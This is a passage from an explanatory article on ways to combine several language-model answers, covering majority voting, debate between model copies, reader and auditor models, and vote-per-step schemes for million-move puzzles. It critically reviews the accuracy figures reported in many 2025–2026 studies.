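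Ferreira and colleagues found one model, Llama 4 Scout, whose copies did better in debate than in a vote with the same number of answers when each copy had a very different role. Debate scored 87% against 83% for voting on MMLU, and 91% against 89% on CommonsenseQA. With 100 questions per test and 23 models, a few such results are likely by chance, and the researchers call this one an anecdote. But Scout was the largest model they tested, so roles and debate might work better for larger models. Debate beat voting by a statistically significant margin in only one case, on MMLU, where the teams of five combined four different models instead of using copies of one.

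Nguyen and colleagues found debate significantly ahead in 0.5% of combinations, or about five out of 980, which chance could also produce. They cite a contrary result by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), who found debate ahead of voting when each copy had its own context, so that reading did not use up a shared allowance. Copies that Zhu and colleagues trained to report their confidence also beat a plain vote, but this required the extra training as well as debate.

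### What equal accuracy can hide

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen scored 80.3% on HellaSwag both by majority vote and after two rounds of debate. The scores could match because the copies kept all their answers, or because debate corrected, for example, 30 wrong majorities and made 30 correct ones wrong.

If debate corrects many answers and spoils just as many, a method that prevented the harmful changes could make it much better than a vote, whereas a debate that changes nothing can be skipped to save tokens. For Llama on MuSiQue, debate corrected 47 of the vote's answers and spoiled 37, for a net gain of ten questions. Always choosing correctly between the vote and the debate would have scored 56.0%, compared with 43.7% for debate alone.

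Part of that potential gain would exist without debate, because two separate three-sample votes would also disagree on some questions, and choosing the better of the two each time would raise accuracy. To measure the effect of reading the other answers, researchers need to compare each copy's answers before and after the exchange, and run a control in which the copies answer again without reading the others' answers.

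## Replacing the vote with a model that reads the answers

A vote counts final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them, so a correct answer loses whenever a wrong one has more votes. The alternative is to give all the solutions to another copy of the model, or to a different model, and have it choose the answer. That model can choose a minority answer if the reasoning behind it is better.

### Eight solutions, two of them correct

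Suppose eight copies answer the question about how far Henry rides between his two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Four copies forget the last 15 miles and answer 40, two correctly answer 25, and the other two answer 45 and 35. The vote returns 40. Weighting the votes by confidence would make 25 win only if each correct solution counted more than twice as much as each solution for 40.

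A model that reads the solutions can compare them instead of counting votes. The solutions that answer 40 and one of the solutions that answer 25 all start with 60 − 20, but only the one that answers 25 then subtracts the 15 miles after the last stop. The question asks for the distance between the stops, so the model can settle the disagreement by checking that step. It may still fail, because seeing 40 four times could bias it toward the majority answer, as can happen to a copy in a debate.

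If the reader only selects among the answers it receives, its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared the vote with this limit, using 16 answers from each of three models to each of 150 questions. The vote was correct in 78.4% of cases and coverage was 87.7%, so a perfect selector would have improved on the vote by only 9.3 percentage points.

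A reader can also overturn correct votes, which are far more common than correct minorities. In this experiment, a reader that sided with half of the correct minorities would gain about 4.7 points, but overturning 6% of the correct votes would cancel that gain.

### Auditing the points where solutions diverge

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a reader that concentrates on the places where solutions part ways. It works in four steps:

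1. Software splits each solution into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree. They share a path while their steps match and separate into branches where the steps differ.
3. At the first fork, a language model called the auditor receives the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the arithmetic, the logic and any unsupported assumptions, and picks a branch.
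4. The software follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

The auditor also receives the number of copies on each branch, but its instructions tell it to judge the reasoning and not its popularity.

In one example from the paper, the task is to work out how many pizzas six friends need. They eat 36 slices of cheese pizza, at 12 slices per pizza, and 24 slices of pepperoni, at 8 per pizza, so the answer is six. One copy added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, and another counted a seventh person who was not eating. The auditor rejected both branches at the steps where the mistakes occurred.

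In the main tests, three copies of a small Llama or Qwen model worked on each problem together, and the audit replaced the closing vote. After a debate, accuracy in percent was:

| Test | Vote | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| AMC | 19.3 | 24.7 |
| MATH | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 67.6 | 69.7 |

The average gain across four ways of organising the copies was about 3.2 points. The gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where voting was already correct about 93% of the time.

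Yang and colleagues also separated questions with a correct majority from those where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. They compared the audit with a model that judged whole solutions and a model that solved the problem again. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
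| Judging whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Solving again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| Audit | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, the audit chose the correct answer in about two thirds of the cases where only a minority of the copies had it, and it overturned fewer than 3% of the correct majorities. The paper does not give the number of questions in each group. The "majority right" group probably leaves out questions on which all the copies agreed, because a judge that overturned 10% of all correct majorities on GSM8K would have lost more than eight points overall, and in the main results the judge never scored more than 2.3 points below the vote.

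The auditor normally came from the same model family as the copies, but its extra training used outside information. The researchers took problems with known answers, found forks where one branch led to the correct answer, and trained the auditor to prefer that branch. In two further tests, accuracy on MuSiQue was 29.8% with a vote, 32.3% with an untrained auditor and 34.2% with a trained one, and the figures on TriviaQA were 59.9%, 60.9% and 63.4%. Comparing branches therefore helped even without the training, but on TriviaQA most of the gain came from the training.

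The TriviaQA results also show that the share of correct minorities rescued is not enough to judge a method. The model that judged whole solutions rescued 53.0% of them and the trained auditor only 47.7%, yet the judge was less accurate than the vote. The published figures imply that, across 3,000 questions, the judge corrected about 150 wrong votes but overturned about 190 correct ones, while the auditor corrected about 137 and overturned about 32. For 76% of the wrong votes, no copy had given the correct answer, so neither method could have corrected them.

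### Training a model to combine solutions

The model that reads the answers can also write a new solution using parts of them. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do this. Its prompt contains a problem and eight solutions from the original Qwen3-1.7B, with a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct. The trained model must correct mistakes, fill gaps and produce a final solution.

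The training used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and rewarded the reader only when its final answer was correct. The researchers tested it on AIME and on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 30 problems from each year. Accuracy in percent was:

| Test | Coverage of eight samples | Vote | Untrained reader | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
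| AIME 2024 | 76.5 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.4 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 36.7 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.3 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 |

Without the training, the same model did no better than a vote on average, but with it, the model beat a vote by about four points. Reading also took fairly little compute, since the reader wrote about 3,000 tokens, compared with more than 10,000 for each original solution.

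The reader did best when its training set combined cases where the majority was wrong with a moderate number where it was right. Training only on wrong-majority cases gave 64.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, hardly above the untrained reader. Such training does little to teach a model when the majority is right.

Training on known answers might have improved the model's mathematics rather than its ability to compare solutions. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained the original solver on the same problems. Its single-sample accuracy fell slightly on AIME 2024 and rose by between 0.9 and 4.7 points on the other tests, far less than the gain from reading the answers. They do not report the result of a vote among eight samples from this retrained solver, which would be the fairer comparison because training can change which answer is most common.

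In another version, one model was trained both to solve problems and to combine solutions, and it did almost as well as the separate reader. The solver and the reader can therefore be copies of one model, although that model was trained using verified answers.

The gains were largest when even the most common answer had few votes. When most of the eight solutions agreed, the trained reader only matched the vote. These results are good evidence that a reader can choose well among scattered answers, but not that it can overturn a large wrong majority.

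### Repeated reading and rewriting

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, used the same model to write solutions and to read them, over repeated rounds. The model first writes 16 solutions. It then writes 16 new ones, each after reading four picked at random from the previous set, and repeats this for ten rounds. The final answer comes from a solution picked at random from the last set, without a vote.

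This is close to a debate, except that each copy reads only some of the other solutions. The random selection slows the spread of any one answer and so preserves variety for longer. The researchers compared the method with a vote that used the same number of generated solutions, about 160. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy in percent was:

| Test | One sample | Vote | Ten rounds of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
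| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| Logic games | 53.9 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| SuperGPQA (multiple-choice knowledge) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

These gains came from the copies alone, without an answer key or extra training. However, the comparison is biased towards reading because it doesn't count the tokens read. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the vote's lead on SuperGPQA to the multiple-choice format.

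On the mathematics tests, coverage within the set stayed roughly constant while average accuracy rose toward that level. The gain therefore came mostly from spreading correct answers that some copies already had. On programming problems, coverage fell by 6 to 8%, so some correct solutions disappeared.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single solutions made the method less accurate on four of five tests. Training that also included sets of solutions to combine, again with verified answers, made it more accurate on four of the five.

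How much a single reading helps depends on how many of the solutions are correct. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) compared reading with a vote and with a fresh attempt by a copy that saw no earlier solutions. When exactly one solution was correct, the reader was right 67.2% of the time and the vote 15.6%. When two or more were correct, the vote was right 96.0% of the time and the reader 88.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When every solution was wrong, the reader scored 12.3 points below the fresh attempt, so reading shared errors made it less likely to find the correct answer.

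Stronger models used as readers can also recover correct minority answers. *PoTRE* (2026) examined questions where several wrong answers outvoted one correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recovered the correct answer on 58 of 140 such questions, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 56 of 170. The paper reports net accuracy gains of 2.32 and 2.24 points, but these equal the recovered answers as a share of 2,500 questions, so they appear to leave out any correct majorities that the reader overturned.

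### Two copies assigned opposite answers

Another way to protect a minority answer is to assign a copy to argue for it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be less capable than either. In Henry's ride, one copy would have to defend 40 and another 25, whatever each had answered before. Neither could switch sides, so the copies could not settle on 40 before one had argued for 25.

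Debate still depends on at least one copy proposing the correct answer. If all eight had missed it, both sides would defend wrong answers. Even when one side is correct, its defender has to find the flaw in the other argument. If a misconception in the shared weights hides that flaw, the defender can only repeat its answer, and a judge with the same weights has no better basis for choosing between the two sides.

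Debate's early successes depended partly on the debaters having information that the judge lacked. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and debate produced more accurate judgments than a single adviser. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. When copies of one model all receive the same question, the judge likewise has the same information as the debaters.

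The single adviser is also a weak baseline if it has to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in earlier studies with human judges to such an adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Comparing with the judge's own earlier answer avoids that problem.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with advice from a single adviser in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns each. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

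Guessing between the two statements could have raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would be too small to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Stronger evidence for human judges comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from one model.

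Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. They also tried panels of three to seven AI judges, which did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the rules they tested.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate without forced opposition. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no clear difference in two.

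In the three successful pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had the critic's response. Copies of one model have the same abilities, so using them as critic and judge would resemble the unsuccessful pairings more than the successful ones. But the experiment did not test copies directly, because the critic and judge were different models in all five pairings.

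### Errors that a copy can recognise

A copy that rarely produces the correct solution may still prefer it when shown it. Whether reading the answers can help therefore depends on R rather than Q. R is the chance that a copy picks the correct solution after reading both it and a popular wrong one. A shared error is recognisable if R is above one half and unrecognisable if R is below one half.

Suppose each sample has a probability Q of 0.25 of being correct, and every wrong sample gives the same answer. A vote among eight samples, with ties broken at random, is correct about 7% of the time, although at least one sample is correct 90% of the time. Let R be the probability that a single reader chooses the correct answer when at least one sample contains it. If R is 0.7 regardless of how many samples are correct, the reader is right about 63% of the time. If R is 0.4, the reader is right about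 36% of the time, which is still better than the vote.

Adding more readers brings back the voting ceiling. If many copies read the same eight solutions and vote on them, their accuracy on this question approaches 90% when R is 0.7 and zero when R is 0.4. The readers share weights just as the solvers do, so they can share a preference for the wrong solution.

Forgetting the last 15 miles is probably a recognisable error, because the correct solution uses a number from the question that the wrong one leaves out. A false date that the copies learned in training is harder to recognise. A copy that reads two confidently stated dates has nothing in either argument to check and must rely on the same memory that produced the error. Young's result that debate between models with identical knowledge adds nothing applies most directly to errors of this second kind.

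The experiments fit this distinction only roughly. Repeated reading helped most on competition mathematics and did not beat a vote on SuperGPQA. The audit gained more on AMC than on MMLU. However, the trained auditor also gained 3.5 points on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The auditor may have been able to recognise some of the errors on TriviaQA, or its training may have taught it which kinds of claims to distrust.

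Researchers could measure R directly by taking questions that the majority got wrong and showing a copy one correct and one wrong solution to each, in both orders and without the vote counts. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, but their auditor had extra training and could see how many copies supported each branch. Checks from outside the model, such as running a program to see whether it works, can catch errors that no copy would recognise by reading.

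## Voting in competition entries and long automated tasks

People who build systems for competitions or long automated tasks combine a model, prompts, software tools and often a vote, and adjust them all until the system works. A good result shows that the design works under real limits on time and hardware. It rarely shows how much the vote contributed, because few builders run the same system without it.

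### A mathematics competition with a five-hour limit

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, or AIMO 3, gave each entry five hours and one H100 graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes one entry and dozens of variations on it. The main version had an average of about 340 seconds per problem and ran eight copies of GPT-OSS-120B on each, all with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. The copies could write and run Python code. The software stopped early if four copies agreed on an answer, and otherwise took a vote that gave more weight to attempts with low entropy.

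Nitarach submitted this version unchanged 21 times. It solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and scores from 34 to 42. Most variations ran only once, so a difference of two or three problems from the average could easily be chance. No submission used a single attempt per problem, so the vote's own contribution is unknown.

### Giving the voters different strategies

Nitarach wanted to raise the effective number of votes. If the error correlation ρ were 0.3, eight attempts would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. The value 0.3 is an illustration and not a measurement. To make shared errors less common, Nitarach told some copies to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it:

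| Copies with the original prompt | Copies with other strategies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes the results worse, but the three mixtures' scores average 39.3, the same as the original system. Each mixture ran only once, so a real effect of two problems in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

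One of Nitarach's explanations is that the other strategies were weaker, so any reduction in shared errors came with less accurate votes. Some results support this. When all eight copies used the same alternative strategy, they scored 37 with small cases, 39 with working backwards and 36 with classifying first. Writing code first looked promising with a score of 41, but two repeat runs scored 38 and 34.

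The other explanation is that a temperature of 1 had already removed the correlation between errors. Nitarach estimated ρ separately for 19 problems, and every estimate was negative. But the formula gives −1/(N − 1) for N votes whenever some are right and some are wrong. With eight votes, the result is −1/7 whether one or seven copies found the answer, so the estimates contain no information about the model. Nitarach also had to leave out the problems on which all copies were right or all were wrong, which are the clearest signs of correlation. A usable estimate would combine results from many problems, since ρ comes from differences between them.

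### Model choice and vote size

The choice of model predicted the score much better than the number of votes did:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 39.3 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 28.3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 31.0 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 26 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 | 23 | 1 |

The larger GPT-OSS model scored higher with three attempts than the smaller one did with eight. When each had eight attempts, the larger model solved 8.3 more problems, a bigger improvement than any change of prompt or temperature produced.

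The smaller model did worse with 32 attempts than in any of its three runs with eight. Nitarach attributes this to the attempts sharing one processor and a fixed time limit, which left each less time to finish. The explanation is plausible but rests on a single run. Voting theory does not account for additional votes taking time away from the others.

Nitarach also plots the scores against single-attempt accuracy, given as 0.69 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.61 for GPT-OSS-20B. Nitarach calculated these accuracies from the vote scores, assuming that every problem was equally hard and that a correct result needed more than half of the votes, so the accuracies and scores were guaranteed to be closely related. The evidence that the model matters is the difference in scores.

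The competition's hosts estimated that GPT-OSS-120B would solve about 45.5 of the private problems at least once in 20 attempts, roughly six more than the entry's average. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers that lost the vote. That probably explains some of it, but the entry made at most eight attempts per problem, so it would also have found correct answers to fewer problems.

Comparisons between years are even harder to interpret. The winner of the first competition solved 29 problems with 48 attempts at each, the winner of the second solved 34 with 64, and the top leaderboard score in the third was 46. Nitarach reads this as a move from large votes to better models, but the problems and the hardware changed too. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes the company's winning entry in the second competition, which ran on four L4 processors and also relied on extra training and a special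 method of selecting answers.

### A million moves without an error

The strongest case for voting among copies comes from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that copies of GPT-4.1 mini made all of those moves correctly.

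Their system uses a separate model call for each vote on each move. Each copy receives the rules, the solution procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so it does not have to keep track of a long history. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the copies that vote on the following move.

For each move, the software samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. The researchers used k = 3. If the first three copies agree, as on easy moves, the vote ends there. Disputed moves take more votes. For example, if the answers come in as A, B, A, A, A, the vote ends after the fifth, with four votes to one.

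GPT-4.1 mini made errors in about one in 1,000 of its answers of normal length. Without voting, that rate would produce about a thousand wrong moves over the whole puzzle, and a single wrong move would ruin the solution. Voting among complete solutions would also fail, because almost none of them would be correct. At the same error rate, a copy would get even 10,000 moves all right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

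### Why the required lead grows slowly

Suppose that each vote on a move is correct with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to the same answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it has m wrong votes, it has m + k correct ones, and its probability is p^(m + k) × (1 − p)^m. Now reverse every vote. The new series ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability p^m × (1 − p)^(m + k). The first series is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever m is. This holds for every such pair, so

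odds of a correct decision = (p / (1 − p))^k

If p is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 with k = 1, 81 to 1 with k = 2 and 729 to 1 with k = 3. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by nine.

A task with s steps has s chances to fail, so the probability of at least one error is no more than s × ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep this below a chosen limit δ, the lead must satisfy

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p / (1 − p))

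The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With p = 0.9 and a 5% limit on the chance of failure, a million steps need a lead of 8 votes and a billion steps need a lead of 11. The total number of calls grows a little faster than the number of steps, because longer tasks need slightly more votes per step.

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would leave about a 65% chance of at least one mistake in the full puzzle. A lead of three would reduce that to about 0.1%. These figures assume the same error rate on every move, which turned out not to be quite true.

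### Moves on which several copies failed

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But the test covered only about 1% of the puzzle, so it would probably have missed a single move on which most copies fail.

In the full run, the researchers counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had been equally hard, there should have been at most one or two. There were many more when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, often because the copy had become confused and kept repeating the same reasoning.

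The final system therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled another. The researchers call this red-flagging. It made double errors less common without requiring knowledge of the correct move. However, it cannot catch a wrong answer that is short and correctly formatted, and at least one move produced several such answers.

On move 10,241, the copies had to move disk 2, which lay on top of a stack. The prompt lists each stack from bottom to top, but some copies read the list from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. It took 18 answers for the correct move to lead by three votes. The published wrong answers make the same illegal move but give different resulting positions. The software compared both the move and the position, so it counted these as different answers and split the votes for the shared error.

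### One move with a wrong leading answer

The rule fails if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one on even a single move. If p is 0.4 on one move and the other votes all go to the same wrong answer, the system chooses correctly about 23% of the time with a required lead of three, and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten. Getting one such question wrong on an ordinary test loses one point, but in the puzzle it ruins the whole solution because all the later moves start from a wrong position.

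Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces have to change places on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the solution procedure, and each call made one move. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set to low, solved the whole puzzle, in percent of 50 runs:

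| Pieces in each block | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Vote with a lead of three | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Vote with lookahead | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Length alone cannot explain these results, since voting solved almost every puzzle with 16 pieces and none with 15. With 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 got some moves wrong more than half the time, and the copies kept agreeing on the same mistake. By contrast, in the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time.

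When the copies disagree about a move, lookahead has each of them predict the next eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it. The software then counts their predictions for the disputed move. A mistake may become obvious a few moves later, and the difficult move may be easier for a copy that starts one move earlier. Lookahead can therefore make the correct answer the most common one, which more votes on the original prompt could not do. But the software only uses it after a disagreement, so it does not catch a mistake that every copy makes.

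The difficult moves were largely different for different models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that mixing models could therefore help.

### Tasks with and without a known procedure

The Tower of Hanoi is well suited to step-by-step voting. The prompt includes a rule that determines every move. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, and on the remaining turns only one legal move leaves it in place. The copies therefore never have to decide how to divide the task or what to try next. Each step has one correct answer, so software can count votes by checking which answers match exactly. Because the researchers knew the correct moves in advance, they could also measure the error rate on a sample before choosing k.

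Cognizant's announcement of the result, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but they aimed to test whether a model could carry out a long task reliably. Checkers Jumping shows that a known procedure is not enough if the model misapplies it at some step.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 mini divide up multiplication problems themselves, voting on how to do it. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. However, multiplication has an exact answer and familiar ways of dividing it up, and many practical tasks have neither.

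Votes on whole plans have been less successful. In DisasterBench, a model plans a disaster response by choosing from 26 software tools and deciding which tools' outputs feed into which others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, drew more than 30 plans for each of 183 tasks from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. On 10% to 19% of the tasks, depending on the model and the method, the copies found a correct plan but it lost the vote. Accuracy mostly stopped improving after four to eight plans, while coverage (the share of tasks with at least one correct plan) continued to rise.

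The researchers examined 60 of the rejected cases to see whether the grading was too strict. In 57 of them, the winning plan had a real error, such as the wrong tool or the wrong input. They also tried a verifier that read the tools' specifications. It corrected 90 wrong votes but overturned 175 correct ones.

Their experiment does separate the effect of the prompt from the rest of the method. With GPT-4o-mini, a method labelled as tree search found correct plans for 153 tasks, compared with 139 for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling with the tree search's prompt, but no tree, found correct plans for 154, so the gain came from the prompt.

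### Commercial products that run several attempts

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, name Grok 4 Heavy, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think as commercial systems that combine parallel attempts with longer reasoning. This could mean a plain vote or a model that reads all the attempts and writes a new answer. A high score from one of these systems is evidence for voting only if its developer explains how it combines the attempts and reports the score of a single attempt for comparison.
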